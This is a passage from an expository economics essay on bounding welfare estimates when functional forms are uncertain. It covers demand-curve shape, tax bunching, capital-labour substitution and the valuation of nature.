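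To rule out such behaviour, the analyst limits the gradient of the demand curve. The gradient can be an ordinary slope or, with logarithms on both axes, the price elasticity, which is the percentage change in quantity for a one percent rise in price. Suppose the elasticity lies between −0.5 and −1.5 at every price from 1 to 2. A curve with constant elasticity is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so the lines with elasticities −0.5 and −1.5 through each of the two observed points enclose a parallelogram. Every permitted curve must stay inside it.

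The upper edge of the parallelogram gives the largest loss. Along it, demand responds as weakly as the limits allow until the price reaches 1.41, and then as strongly as they allow. This keeps the quantity high for as long as possible while ensuring that it ends at 0.5. The lower edge reverses the order and gives the smallest loss. Both edges are permitted demand curves, so narrowing the bounds would require further assumptions.

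An analyst can instead restrict the curvature of demand. Many trade economists assume Marshall's second law, that demand becomes more elastic as the price rises. On logarithmic axes, such a curve lies on or above the straight line between the observed points. That line represents constant-elasticity (CES) demand, which therefore gives the smallest loss consistent with Marshall's law. Another common assumption is that demand is convex, meaning that quantity falls more slowly as the price rises. On ordinary axes, a convex curve lies on or below the straight line between the points, so linear demand gives the largest loss.

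| Assumption about demand between the two prices | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes down | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Elasticity between −0.01 and −3.18 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| Elasticity between −0.5 and −1.5 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Marshall's second law and convexity | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Researchers usually pick linear or CES demand for convenience. Kang and Vasserman show that the resulting estimate lies at one end of the range for a family of plausible curves, though a reader might take it for a middling one. Exponential demand is also an extreme case, giving the smallest loss if the logarithm of demand is concave in price.

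The bounds are fairly tight because the loss is an integral, and integration averages errors that estimating curvature would magnify. Kang and Vasserman describe their result as the converse of a 1983 critique by Bulow and Pfleiderer, who pointed out that two demand curves can lie close together yet have very different elasticities. Conversely, two curves with different shapes can enclose nearly the same area, especially when both must pass through the same two points.

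The bounds are proportionally wider for the deadweight loss, the part of the buyers' loss that nobody else receives. Subtracting the tax revenue of 0.5 from the bounds on the buyers' loss for elasticities between −0.5 and −1.5 leaves a deadweight loss between 0.14 and 0.26. Revenue is known exactly, so all the uncertainty about the demand curve's shape is in the deadweight loss, and its upper bound is almost twice the lower one.

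### How wrong the curve would have to be

Often the practical question is whether a policy is worth its cost, and then the exact loss matters less than whether it exceeds the policy's benefit. Suppose the tax in the example pays for something worth 0.75. With CES demand, buyers lose 0.69, so the policy is worth its cost. If the elasticity can instead vary by some percentage above or below its average of −1, it has to vary by about 45 percent before any permitted curve produces a loss of 0.75. If the benefit were only 0.70, a variation of six percent would be enough for the loss to reach it. If the benefit were above 1, the policy would be worth its cost under every downward-sloping curve through the two points.

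The 2025 paper uses this reasoning to define two robustness measures, one for variation in the gradient (r*) and one for curvature (κ*). Each measures how far the true curve must depart from the assumed form before the conclusion can fail. Kang and Vasserman set r* to 1 and κ* to infinity when every curve through the observed points supports the conclusion. A researcher who doesn't want to defend particular limits can publish these numbers and let readers judge whether a departure that large is believable.

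Kang and Vasserman suggest basing that judgment on elasticities measured at the two observed prices, or in comparable markets. They cite a survey of 160 studies of American food demand in which every elasticity lay between −3.18 and −0.01. The second row of the table above uses those limits, and the result is not much better than the box. Limits safe enough for everyone to accept can provide very little information. Another weakness is that theorists often adopt curvature assumptions to make their models work. Paul Krugman imposed Marshall's second law "without apology" in a 1979 trade model because it seemed necessary for reasonable results. Kang and Vasserman say that later work on how firms set markups supports the law, but that support comes from prices firms have actually charged.

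### Gas bills, tariffs and pensions

The 2022 version applies the method to several published studies. One is of a Californian programme that gives poor households a 20 percent discount on gas, lowering the average price from $0.95 to $0.75 per therm. Hahn and Metcalfe measured elasticities of −0.35 for subsidized households and −0.14 for the rest, and assumed that demand was linear. They estimated a gain of $5.1 million for the subsidized households and a loss of $3.1 million for the others, who pay more to fund the discount. Both figures include environmental costs. After administration costs of about $7 million, they put the net loss at $4.8 million.

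Kang and Vasserman drop the linear form and let the elasticities vary along each curve. The programme still loses money when they vary by more than 50 percent of their estimated values, and a net gain becomes possible only when they vary considerably more. This is good evidence for Hahn and Metcalfe's conclusion, but the case is favourable. The price without the programme would lie between the two current prices, so nobody has to extrapolate by more than 20 cents, and the administrative cost is large compared with the gains and losses that depend on the curve. Kang and Vasserman note that less variation might reverse the result if the administrative cost were lower.

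Amiti, Redding and Weinstein estimated the deadweight loss from the 2018 US tariffs with linear demand, while other teams used CES demand. Kang and Vasserman take the same customs data, compare each product's price and quantity before and after its tariff, and add up the losses. Under Marshall's second law and convexity, the total deadweight loss for 2018 is between $12.6 billion and $16.8 billion. The width of this range is a third of the CES estimate. The linear and CES estimates are nearly equal in the early months, when tariffs were few and small, and diverge as the tariffs grow. Including the $15.6 billion that the government collected, the total cost to American buyers is between $28.2 billion and $32.4 billion.

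The choice between two standard demand curves therefore changes the estimated loss by $4.2 billion, even though both prices are observed for every product. The upper figure also depends heavily on the assumption that demand is convex. Without that assumption, if elasticities can vary by just five percent around their averages, monthly losses can exceed the convex bound from October onwards.

For Britain's first old-age pension, by contrast, the shape of the demand curve hardly matters, because about nine in ten of the retired workers would have retired anyway. Under an Act of 1908, the pension paid most recipients 260 shillings a year, and the share of eligible workers who were retired rose from 52 to 58 percent. Giesecke and Jäger had assumed that the people who retired because of the pension gained nothing from it, which gives a benefit to workers of 0.91 shillings per shilling spent. The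 benefit can't exceed one shilling, so even the box, from 0.91 to 1, is narrow. If the distribution of the payments workers would need to retire is convex and log-concave, the range shrinks to between 0.953 and 0.954.

### Adding the sellers

The tariff calculation assumes that supply is flat and sellers lose nothing. *Robust Welfare under Imperfect Competition* (von Beringe and Whitmeyer, 2026) relaxes these assumptions. The analyst again observes the market before and after a tax change, but also chooses a range for pass-through (how much the price rises per unit of extra tax) and a range for market power. Market power runs from 0 for perfect competition to 1 for monopoly, and equals 1/n when n identical firms compete by choosing quantities.

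They prove that the extreme cases again have a simple form. Pass-through is at one of its limits up to some price and at the other limit above it. Market power stays at one end of its range at all prices. The gradient of demand, on the chosen scale, takes only its two limiting values and switches between them at most twice. An analyst can therefore bound buyers' welfare, sellers' profits and total welfare by computing a short list of candidates and taking the largest and smallest results. For limits on curvature, the problem remains open when a higher quantity raises the welfare measure at some prices and lowers it at others.

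Market power can matter more than the shape of demand. In the example above, suppose the tax rises from 0 to 1 and sellers pass on all of it. With perfect competition and elasticities between −0.5 and −1.5, the deadweight loss was between 0.14 and 0.26. If the market-power parameter could be as high as 0.2, as with five equal competitors, the upper bound rises to 0.41. It rises because firms with market power charge more than their costs, so each sale the tax prevents also eliminates the profit on that sale.

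### Going beyond both prices

Everything so far depends on having an observed point at or near each end of the range. Suppose the price of the taxed good rises above 2, where no sales have been observed. The same assumptions about demand give these additional losses.

| Assumption | Price rises from 2 to 10 | Good disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes down | 0 to 4.00 | 0 to no limit |
| Elasticity between −0.5 and −1.5 | 1.11 to 2.47 | 2.00 to no limit |
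| Marshall's second law and convexity | 0.25 to 1.61 | 0.25 to no limit |

Marshall's law and convexity gave the narrowest range between the observed prices, 0.69 to 0.75. Beyond those prices, the same two assumptions allow any loss from a quarter of a unit to infinity. A convex curve that runs below the straight line between two points runs above that line outside them, so linear demand gives the largest loss between the observed prices and the smallest beyond them, while CES demand does the reverse. A researcher who chose CES demand as the cautious option for a tariff would therefore be making the least cautious choice under Marshall's law when valuing a product's disappearance.

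The infinite values arise because these assumptions allow demand to fall by one percent or less for each one percent rise in price, however high the price gets. Buyers' spending then never declines as the price rises, and the area grows without limit. A choke price would prevent this, as would an elasticity whose size stays above, for example, 1.1 at high prices, but sales at prices of 1 and 2 can't show that either holds.

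Infinite bounds can also arise outside this example. *Counterfactual and Welfare Analysis with an Approximate Model* (2020) derives bounds on consumer surplus at new prices from purchases at a limited set of old ones, and some of these bounds can be infinite. For moderate price changes, bounds can be more informative. Using rideshare data, Bodoh-Creed and co-authors obtain informative bounds on demand at prices outside the sample by requiring that demand fall as prices rise and that any candidate model reproduce the shift in total demand that followed a known price change. Such bounds can be enough for a company revising its fares, since it doesn't need to know what a ride would be worth if there were hardly any rides.

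Shortages can require that kind of knowledge. *Chaos and Misallocation under Price Controls* (Albrecht, Tabarrok and Whitmeyer 2026) studies the American gasoline crisis of 1973–74, when the government held the price below the market level. In February 1974 the national shortage was about nine percent, but it was spread unevenly. More than 90 percent of the stations surveyed in Connecticut and Massachusetts had run out or were limiting purchases, while those in Idaho and Montana reported no problems. The paper's explanation resembles the one for the household whose optimizer used a weighted sum. When the controlled price is the same everywhere, a supplier earns the same revenue from a gallon wherever it goes, so a tiny difference in delivery cost is enough to send all the fuel to one place. As a result, some markets are fully supplied while others get little or nothing.

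The standard estimate of the damage, called the Harberger triangle, counts only the loss from the smaller total quantity and assumes that fuel goes where people value it most. Adding the loss from misallocated fuel requires knowing how much drivers at the stations that ran short would have paid. Albrecht and colleagues assume elasticities between 0.2 and 0.4 in size and search for the demand curves that make this misallocation loss as small or as large as possible. They find that it is between 1.09 and 8.75 times the Harberger triangle.

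If the assumed elasticities are right, the lower end implies that the usual estimate misses at least half of the total damage. The upper end depends much more on the analyst's assumptions. If all markets share one elasticity and the value of another gallon at each station is treated as known, the misallocation loss is between 4.4 and 8.9 percent of normal spending on gasoline. If those values are also uncertain and elasticities differ between markets, the range widens to 2.2 to 17.7 percent. In this calculation the undersupplied stations still receive about two thirds of their normal supply, which is some way from the extreme of receiving nothing.

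Albrecht and colleagues then cap the choke price by assuming that nobody would pay more than four times the normal price, even for the first gallon. The lower bound doesn't change, but the upper bound falls from 17.7 to 12.4 percent of spending, or 6.12 times the triangle. They treat the capped range as a robustness check and keep the wider one as their main result. That seems right, since sales at the controlled price provide no evidence for choosing a cap of four times the normal price rather than three or ten times.

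## Earnings at a tax threshold

The demand studies compared the same market at two prices, but economists who study income tax often have records from only one tax schedule. Under that schedule, people face different tax rates because they earn different amounts. People who earn different amounts probably also have different tastes, which makes curvature hard to identify even at the status quo.

These economists want to estimate the elasticity of taxable income, the percentage change in income that goes with a one percent change in the net-of-tax rate (the share of an extra unit of earnings a person keeps). A government needs this elasticity to predict how much revenue a tax change will raise.

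### The cost of earning a little more

Most of this research uses the isoelastic utility function. A person who earns Y before tax and consumes C has utility

U = C − N/(1 + 1/ε) · (Y/N)^(1 + 1/ε).

The second term is the cost of earning, in effort and lost free time. N differs between people, and economists usually call it ability, although it also reflects how much people like to work. Differentiating the cost with respect to Y gives the marginal cost of earning, (Y/N)^(1/ε). This is the MRS between earnings and consumption, because it is the extra consumption that would just compensate the person for earning one more unit. In logarithms,

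log MRS = (log Y − log N)/ε.

This is a straight line, like the one for the CES household, and its slope, 1/ε, measures curvature. Earning one percent more raises the marginal cost by about 2.7 percent if ε is 0.37 and 1.3 percent if ε is 0.75. N affects only the height of the line.

At a constant tax rate t, the person keeps earning until the marginal cost reaches 1 − t, so

Y = N(1 − t)^ε.

The elasticity of taxable income is therefore ε, the inverse of the curvature.

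### An elasticity from a cluster of taxpayers

Saez (1999) proposed estimating ε from what people do at a tax threshold in *Do Taxpayers Bunch at Kink Points?*, which was published in 2010, and many economists have used the method since. Suppose the tax on each further unit of income rises from 20 to 30 percent at an income of 50,000. Someone whose marginal cost of earning at 50,000 is 0.75 gains by working up to that point, because they keep 0.80 of each unit, but would lose by earning more, because they would keep only 0.70. They therefore stop at exactly 50,000. Everyone whose marginal cost there is between 0.70 and 0.80 does the same, which creates a cluster in the income distribution. Economists call this bunching, and a threshold where the marginal rate changes a kink.

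With a 20 percent tax at all incomes, these people would have earned between 50,000 and 50,000 · (0.8/0.7)^ε. On a scale of log income, that stretch has a width of

ε · log(0.8/0.7) ≈ 0.134ε.

The share of people in the cluster equals this width times the average density of log income in the stretch. A density of 0.4 means that each one percent band of income contains about 0.4 percent of the population. If two percent of people bunch and the density would be 0.4 without the jump, then 0.02 = 0.4 × 0.134ε and ε is about 0.37. With a density of 0.2 instead, ε is about 0.75.

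The difference matters for policy because it changes the flat tax rate that raises the most revenue. Under isoelastic utility, that rate is 1/(1 + ε), which is 73 percent for the first elasticity and 57 percent for the second. Both are far above the 20 and 30 percent rates in the data, so the calculation also assumes that the log MRS remains a straight line down to earnings that nobody in the example was observed choosing.

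Nobody observes the density inside the stretch, because the people who would have been there are all at the threshold. Saez adjusts for the effect of the tax, then draws a straight line between the densities on either side. In another widely used method, Chetty and co-authors fit a polynomial to the rest of the income distribution and extend it across the stretch.

### Why one schedule fits any elasticity

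Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2021) prove in *On Bunching and Identification of the Taxable Income Elasticity* that, without such an assumption, neither the cluster nor the rest of the income distribution contains any information about the size of ε.

In their proof, Blomquist and colleagues construct, for any positive elasticity ε, a distribution of N that reproduces the observed incomes. People below the threshold earn N · 0.8^ε and people above it earn N · 0.7^ε, so dividing each income by the corresponding factor gives that person's N. This leaves a gap between the two groups' values of N, and under the chosen ε the people in that gap are exactly those who would stop at the threshold. Placing two percent of the population in the gap, in any pattern, reproduces every income in the data, including the cluster. Blomquist and colleagues also show that the gap can be filled so that the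 distribution of N is smooth where it joins each side.

In the example, these populations all produce the same tax records:

| Elasticity chosen | Highest income in the cluster without the jump | Average density needed in the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50,700 | 1.50 |
| 0.37 | 52,600 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 55,300 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 74,600 | 0.05 |

The cluster rules out an elasticity of zero. If nobody responded to taxes and N varied continuously, two percent of people would have no reason to earn exactly 50,000. But the size of the cluster is only the number of people whose marginal cost at the threshold lies between 0.70 and 0.80. It reflects how tradeoff rates differ between people at one income, so it doesn't measure curvature, which is how one person's tradeoff rate changes with income.

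Saez and Kleven defend the straight line as an approximation, since any smooth density is nearly straight over a short enough interval. Blomquist and colleagues answer that this is circular, because the length of the interval depends on ε, and a researcher who doesn't know ε can't tell whether the interval is short enough.

### Limits on how people differ

If the density just outside the gap is 0.4, the populations in the first and last rows of the table look odd, because the first needs a tall spike in tastes at the threshold and the last needs a large hole. *Better Bunching, Nicer Notching* (Bertanha, McCallum and Seegert, 2021) derives bounds by limiting how steep the density can be, much as limits on the gradient of demand gave bounds on buyers' losses.

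If the density over log income is 0.4 on both sides of the gap, limits on its slope have these effects:

| Largest slope allowed | Smallest ε | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.31 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.26 | no limit |

With a slope of 8, the density can fall from 0.4 to zero while income rises by about five percent. If it can fall any faster, it can reach zero inside the gap before all the bunchers are accounted for and stay at zero over any distance, so the gap can be any length and ε has no upper bound.

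This also weakens the charge of circularity. Suppose the tax rate rose only from 20 to 21 percent and 0.19 percent of people bunched. With the same slope limit of 8, ε would lie between 0.37 and 0.39, and the calculation uses only the observed cluster, the observed densities and the limit. A small kink is therefore more informative for someone willing to defend a limit on the slope. But the limit still has to come from outside the tax records, and a cluster that small is hard to distinguish from ordinary bumps in the income distribution.

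Bertanha and colleagues apply their methods to the US Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low earners whose rules create kinks. For married people with self-employment income, Saez's straight-line method gives an elasticity of 0.77. Bertanha and colleagues get a lower bound of 0.48, under what they consider a conservative slope limit, and an estimate of 0.55 from a third method, which uses recorded characteristics to account for some of the differences between taxpayers. Under a formula that Saez published in 2001, the best top tax rate is 37 percent for an elasticity of 0.77 and 48 percent for 0.48. For unmarried self-employed people the methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, though they could all rest on the same mistake about the gap.

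Real clusters are also blurred, since few people can set their income to the dollar. Researchers therefore exclude a range of incomes around the threshold and use the densities outside it. Blomquist and colleagues tried several ranges on one of Saez's applications, married couples in the 1960s at the point where the tax rate rose from zero to about 16 percent. To get their bounds, they assume that the density of N inside the excluded range stays between its values at the two edges.

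| Incomes excluded around the threshold | Saez's method | Chetty's method | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±$1,000 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.04 to 0.14 |
| ±$2,000 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0 to 0.39 |
| ±$3,000 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0 to 0.91 |
| ±$4,000 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0 to 1.52 |

Saez's preferred estimate was 0.17, with incomes within $1,500 of the threshold excluded. Blomquist and colleagues judged by eye that the kink might affect incomes more than $2,000 from the threshold, but not more than $4,000 from it. If they are right, the last row is the most defensible, and its bounds rule out hardly any elasticity that an economist would propose. The bounds are wider than they would be in a flatter part of the income distribution because the density rises steeply around this threshold and so differs greatly between the two edges of the excluded range.

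### A restriction that can be partly checked

Blomquist and colleagues are sceptical of such bounds, including their own, because the bounds depend on assumptions about tastes that have little support in economic theory. In *Partial Identification from Bunching at Kinks and Notches*, Goff accepts the theorem and looks for an assumption that researchers can at least partly test.

The assumption is bi-log-concavity, which means that the log of the share of people earning less than a given amount and the log of the share earning more are both concave in that amount. This stops the density from falling too fast relative to the share of people still above, or rising too fast relative to the share already below. The assumption holds for log income when income follows a lognormal or Pareto distribution, the two that economists most often use for income and wealth.

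The assumption is a strong restriction when the cluster is sharp. If half of the people in the example earn less than 50,000 and the density on both sides of the cluster is 0.4, Goff's formulas give an elasticity between 0.37 and 0.38. The assumption limits the slope of the density to about 0.3 in this case, far below the slope of 8 at which the upper bound disappears.

Goff also lets people differ in how strongly they respond, whereas under isoelastic utility everyone has the same ε and only N varies. Goff bounds the average elasticity of the people in the cluster, the only people about whom the kink gives direct evidence. The lower bound holds under almost any pattern of differences between them. The upper bound requires a further assumption, which in its simplest version is that the people who bunch occupy the same ranks in the income distribution under either tax rate.

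For self-employed parents of two or more children at a kink in the Earned Income Tax Credit, Goff estimates an elasticity of 0.53 with Saez's method and bounds of 0.27 to 0.58 with bi-log-concavity. Much of the width of these bounds comes from earnings clustering around the kink rather than exactly at it. Sampling error widens the range to 0.09 to 0.82. If the dollar responses of otherwise comparable people can differ by up to $4,000, the upper bound rises from 0.58 to 0.91. An alternative method that doesn't limit those differences gives an upper bound of 21.5, which is too high to be useful for setting a tax.

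Goff tests the assumption with incomes from 1974, the year before the credit began. Those records have no gap at the threshold, and they satisfy bi-log-concavity. The later distribution only has to be close to a stretched or shifted copy of the 1974 one. Researchers can check this on both sides of the kink but must assume it in the middle.

Goff also tested bi-log-concavity in 27 published bunching studies, using the distributions of the logged choice variable, and rejected it in 12. Only three of those rejections were among the 11 studies of personal income, earnings or wealth. Many of the clear failures involved variables such as house prices and charitable gifts. These results are decent support for the assumption where tax researchers most need it, and they justify a bound better than a slope limit chosen by intuition would. They don't weaken the theorem, because the support comes from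 data on other years and other people.

It is unclear what the elasticity measures. Goff notes that wage earners without self-employment income show no visible bunching at the credit's kink. Taken literally, the model implies that they don't respond to taxes at all, but they may be unable to choose their exact earnings. The income response of the self-employed combines every way they have of changing their reported income, so it may be a poor measure of the cost of working longer.

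### Comparing two tax schedules

The theorem applies to a single schedule. In a working-paper version, Blomquist, Newey and colleagues (2017) also prove that, with isoelastic utility, records from two schedules identify ε if the distribution of N is the same under both and some people face a different marginal rate. The researcher needs the whole income distribution, because the clusters alone aren't enough to identify ε.

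Suppose the government abolishes the 30 percent rate in the example, so everyone pays 20 percent. People who were above the threshold now earn (0.8/0.7)^ε times as much as before. If incomes at a given rank near the top rise by 5.1 percent, ε is 0.37. The researcher no longer has to guess how many people have each taste, because people have the same tastes under both schedules.

The condition that N stays the same is hard to meet when the schedules come from different years. If wages near the top also grew by two percent for unrelated reasons, the researcher would estimate an elasticity of 0.52 instead of 0.37. Economists compared tax years long before they studied bunching, usually with another group of taxpayers as a control. Blomquist and colleagues report that early studies of this kind mostly found elasticities between one and three, and later ones between zero and one.

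### When the technology drifts

Economists who study production face the same difficulty. They want to estimate the elasticity of substitution σ between capital and labour, which determines how the split of income between the two changes when one gets cheaper. A country's accounts record output, inputs and pay every year, but technology also changes from year to year. Economists call this technical change biased if it favours one input over the other.

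With a CES function, output Q depends on capital K and labour L through

Q = [(AK)^((σ−1)/σ) + (BL)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)),

where A and B are the efficiencies of capital and labour. If firms minimize costs, and w is the wage and r the cost of using capital,

log(K/L) = σ log(w/r) + (1 − σ) log(B/A).

The last term has the same role here as N had for taxpayers. Suppose that over a decade log(w/r) rises by 0.2 and log(K/L) by 0.1. This could be because σ is 0.5 and technical change had no bias, or because σ is 2 and log(B/A) rose by 0.3. The first technology has the curvature of the harmonic mean, and the second has the low curvature that led the household's optimizer to give up nearly all its heating.

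Output data don't settle the matter. If workers and owners of capital are paid their marginal products and labour's share of income is s, then

B = (Q/L) · s^(σ/(σ−1)) and A = (Q/K) · (1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1)).

For any σ other than 1, these formulas give efficiencies that reproduce each year's output and pay exactly. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978) proved the general result, without assuming the CES form, in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*. Unless the economist assumes something about how technology changes, any time series from one economy could have come from a production function with a different elasticity at the observed points.

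Researchers usually assume that log(B/A) follows a smooth trend, so that they can estimate σ from movements around it. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010) tested how well this works in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*. They simulated economies with known parameters and checked which statistical methods recovered those parameters. Estimating the production function jointly with the equations for capital and labour demand worked better than using a single equation, especially when all quantities were expressed relative to a baseline point.

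The simulations show that estimation can still work despite the theorem if the form of the drift is known, but not that real technology takes that form. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2012) themselves found that a wrong assumption about technical progress can substantially bias the estimate of σ. Grossman and Oberfield (2022), in *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, say of the identification problem that a time trend "simply assumes it away". They add that the trend may absorb the slow movements in wages and capital costs. The estimate would then reflect only firms' response to temporary changes, which is probably smaller than their response to permanent ones.

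Stewart and Li, in *Are Factor Biases and Substitution Identifiable?*, applied the joint method to Canadian accounts for 1961 to 2012. They let the growth rate of each efficiency vary over time, as earlier researchers had done with American data, and first confirmed that their software reproduced the American results. In the Canadian data, the likelihood, which measures how well each set of parameters fits, had four separate peaks, at σ of 0.92, 1.03, 1.18 and 2.22, with the last slightly higher than the others. All four implied sensible overall productivity growth of about one percent a year, but the split of that growth between capital and labour differed.

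The best estimate was also unstable. Stewart and Li tried fixing the parameter that describes how income divides between capital and labour at its observed value of 0.377, almost exactly what the model had estimated. The highest peak moved from 2.22 to 1.03. If capital became ten times cheaper relative to labour, firms would use about 11 times as much capital per worker with a σ of 1.03, and about 160 times as much with a σ of 2.22. Stewart and Li conclude that the impossibility theorem is "manifested in our findings, not overcome by them". Their model does identify σ, because it restricts the form of the drift, but only weakly with half a century of data. The American results may be more reliable, or they may depend more on the assumed form.

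A better solution is to find wage changes unrelated to technology. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, say that identification requires such changes and that they are easier to find for individual factories than for a whole country. Raval, for example, used differences in local wages that arose because some places had become more attractive to live in. Grossman and Oberfield report that this gave elasticities of 0.3 to 0.5 for individual factories.

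The figure for a whole industry is higher, because a rise in wages also shifts sales towards plants that already use more capital. Oberfield and Raval calculate this effect from the differences between plants and get values mostly between 0.5 and 0.7 for American manufacturing, a much narrower range than the one from the Canadian accounts. But their estimates describe how firms respond to wage differences between American localities, which are small compared with a tenfold change in the price of capital.

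## Nature against market consumption

Economists who estimate the value of nature need σ because governments ask them about projects that last a century, during which consumption may grow severalfold while forests, wildlife and the climate deteriorate. They rely mostly on surveys, which come from places with very different incomes but rarely measure how much nature the respondents have. Economists who study production, by contrast, see both capital and labour change from year to year.

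### A price that rises every year

Ecosystem services are the benefits people get from nature. Crops and timber have market prices, but flood protection, clean air and woodland walks mostly don't, so economists use the marginal rate of substitution (MRS) between the service and market consumption as the service's price.

A government deciding whether to protect a forest has to value what the forest will provide in each future year. The World Bank's 2021 accounts of national wealth use a fixed value per hectare for a hundred years, adjusted only for inflation. *Global Evidence on the Income Elasticity of Willingness to Pay* (Drupp, Turk and colleagues, 2025) points out that this implicitly treats nature and consumption as perfect substitutes.

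They use a CES function instead. If C is market consumption, E is ecosystem services and w is the weight on nature, then

price of nature = w/(1 − w) · (C/E)^(1/σ).

The weight is constant, so the price changes only when C/E does. If consumption grows at a rate g_C and nature at g_E, which is negative when nature shrinks, the price grows at

(g_C − g_E)/σ.

Drupp and colleagues call this the relative price change. An analyst can either raise the value of nature by this percentage each year or lower the discount rate for nature by the same number of percentage points.

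Between 1993 and 2016, world output per person grew by 1.82 percent a year. Drupp and colleagues average five trends in nature: forest area, two wildlife indices, air quality and the remaining room for warming below 2°C. The average decline is 1.01 percent a year, so the two growth rates differ by 2.83 percentage points. If both trends continued for a century, people would have about six times as much consumption as today and little more than a third as much nature. The price of nature would be about 5 times today's with σ = 1.70, 17 times with σ = 1 and almost 290 times with σ = 0.5.

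### An elasticity from 396 surveys

Researchers estimate what ecosystem services are worth to people by asking how much they would pay for a programme that provides or protects those services, a method economists call contingent valuation. Drupp and colleagues searched English-language journals from 2000 to 2021 and found 396 usable studies, with 735 pairs of average income and average willingness to pay from 74 countries. The studies cover subjects as varied as river restoration, church forests in Ethiopia and renewable electricity in Turkey. Income averaged about $38,000 a year, and willingness to pay averaged $164.

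They then regressed the logarithm of willingness to pay on the logarithm of income, controlling for the survey's method, the form of payment and the services involved. The slope is the income elasticity of willingness to pay, the percentage by which willingness to pay rises when income rises by one percent. They estimate it at 0.59, with a 95 percent interval of 0.45 to 0.72, so people with twice the income would pay about 50 percent more. Under the CES function, this elasticity equals 1/σ, which gives a σ of 1.70, with an interval of 1.38 to 2.22.

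Multiplying 0.59 by the gap in growth rates gives a relative price change of about 1.7 percent a year. Drupp and colleagues report an interval of 1.40 to 1.92 percent, but this is too narrow, because the ends of the elasticity's interval give 1.3 and 2.0 percent even without allowing for uncertainty about growth.

For forests, they estimate a slightly higher elasticity (0.66) and a smaller gap in growth rates, so the price rises by about 1.3 percent a year. This would raise the World Bank's value for forest services other than timber by 40 percent. A σ of 0.5, which some climate economists assume, would raise it by about 280 percent.

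Sixteen of the studies asked about several sizes of change, for example 10, 25 and 50 percent. Drupp and colleagues kept only the smallest from each study, because it was closest to what respondents had experienced. Averaging the sizes gives nearly the same elasticity, and counting each one separately gives 0.64, or a σ of about 1.6. The rule therefore has little effect on the estimate, but it keeps the data close to nature's current level.

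Other choices matter more. With few controls, the elasticity is 0.38 and σ is 2.6. Studies from Asia give an elasticity of 0.28 (σ of 3.6), and those from Europe give 0.82 (σ of 1.2). In the quarter of the sample with the highest incomes, the elasticity is 1.91, so σ is about 0.5. The 1.91 estimate is imprecise, and the elasticity for the richer half of the sample is 0.71. But the estimate of σ is meant for a future in which most people are richer than today's respondents, so a σ that falls with income would be a serious problem.

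### From richer people to scarcer nature

All these estimates of σ come from differences in income. The CES price depends only on the ratio C/E, so doubling consumption raises it as much as halving nature does, by 50 percent when σ = 1.70. The surveys support the effect of doubling consumption fairly well, since incomes vary widely between them, but the effect of halving nature follows from the choice of function.

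Another value function shows how much depends on this step:

U = C^(1−a)/(1−a) + b · E^(1−k)/(1−k).

The marginal value of nature is b · E^(−k) and that of consumption is C^(−a). Dividing one by the other gives

price of nature = b · C^a · E^(−k).

Here a is the income elasticity, and k is the percentage by which the price rises when nature shrinks by one percent. If every survey took place where nature was equally plentiful, the data would identify a and contain no information about k. The CES function is the special case in which k equals a. In practice, the amount of nature differs between places. If richer places have less of it, the estimate of a is too high because it includes part of the effect of scarcity.

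The price grows at a · g_C − k · g_E. With both elasticities, a and k, at 0.59, growing consumption contributes about 1.1 points of the 1.7 percent and shrinking nature the other 0.6. The income data support only the consumption part, because they would look the same if k were 2 and the total were 3.1 percent a year.

Direct evidence on k is mixed. Drupp and colleagues cite one review of forest studies in which people pay less where there is more forest, as the CES function requires, and another in which people pay more. They also say the effect of the amount of nature is hard to isolate.

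*Scarcity, willingness to pay for species, and imperfect substitutability with market goods* (Conte, Addicott and Millerhaller, 2025) tests whether the income elasticity depends on scarcity. Across all species in the data, the elasticity is 0.44 to 0.51, which implies a σ of about 2. For critically endangered species it is 1.135, which lowers σ to 0.88. This is evidence against a constant σ, and the change is in the more worrying direction. But the comparison is between different species, and people may value tigers differently from sparrows for reasons other than rarity. These values of σ also come from income elasticities, so they don't measure k.

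The step from income to nature would also fail if there were a minimum level of nature that consumption can't replace. Drupp and colleagues give the formula for this case. With the minimum written as M, the price grows at

(1/σ) · (g_C − g_E · E/(E − M)).

If M is 30 percent of today's nature, the price would rise by 1.9 percent a year now and by about 4.5 percent a year after a century, when E would be down to 36 percent. The surveys would still give an income elasticity of 0.59, because in this function, too, the price is proportional to consumption raised to the power 1/σ. A minimum would therefore not show up in the income data. Drupp and colleagues add that a society that managed nature well would stay away from the minimum, and the price would then rise much as before.

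### Losing all of it

The formula for the price values small changes in nature. To value a large loss, an analyst has to add up the prices along the way, as with the area under a demand curve. Suppose nature has a weight of 10 percent, which is only an illustration, and both goods start at 1. The value function then equals 1. If all ecosystem services disappear and σ is above 1, consumption has to rise until

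0.9 · C^(1−1/σ) = 1.

With σ = 1.70, the exponent is 0.41 and C is 1.29, so 29 percent more consumption compensates for the loss of all ecosystem services. The table gives the increase needed for this loss and for smaller ones.

| σ | Lose 10% of nature | Lose half | Lose 90% | Lose all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1.11% | 5.6% | 10% | 11% |
| 2.22 | 1.14% | 6.5% | 15% | 21% |
| 1.70 | 1.15% | 6.8% | 17% | 29% |
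| 1.38 | 1.16% | 7.2% | 20% | 47% |
| 1 | 1.18% | 8.0% | 29% | no amount is enough |
| 0.5 | 1.25% | 12.5% | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

For a 10 percent loss, the values in the table span 0.14 percentage points, a difference too small for any survey of willingness to pay to detect. For a total loss, they range from 21 to 47 percent across the interval that Drupp and colleagues report for σ. If σ is 1 or less, nature is essential, meaning that no amount of consumption makes up for losing all of it.

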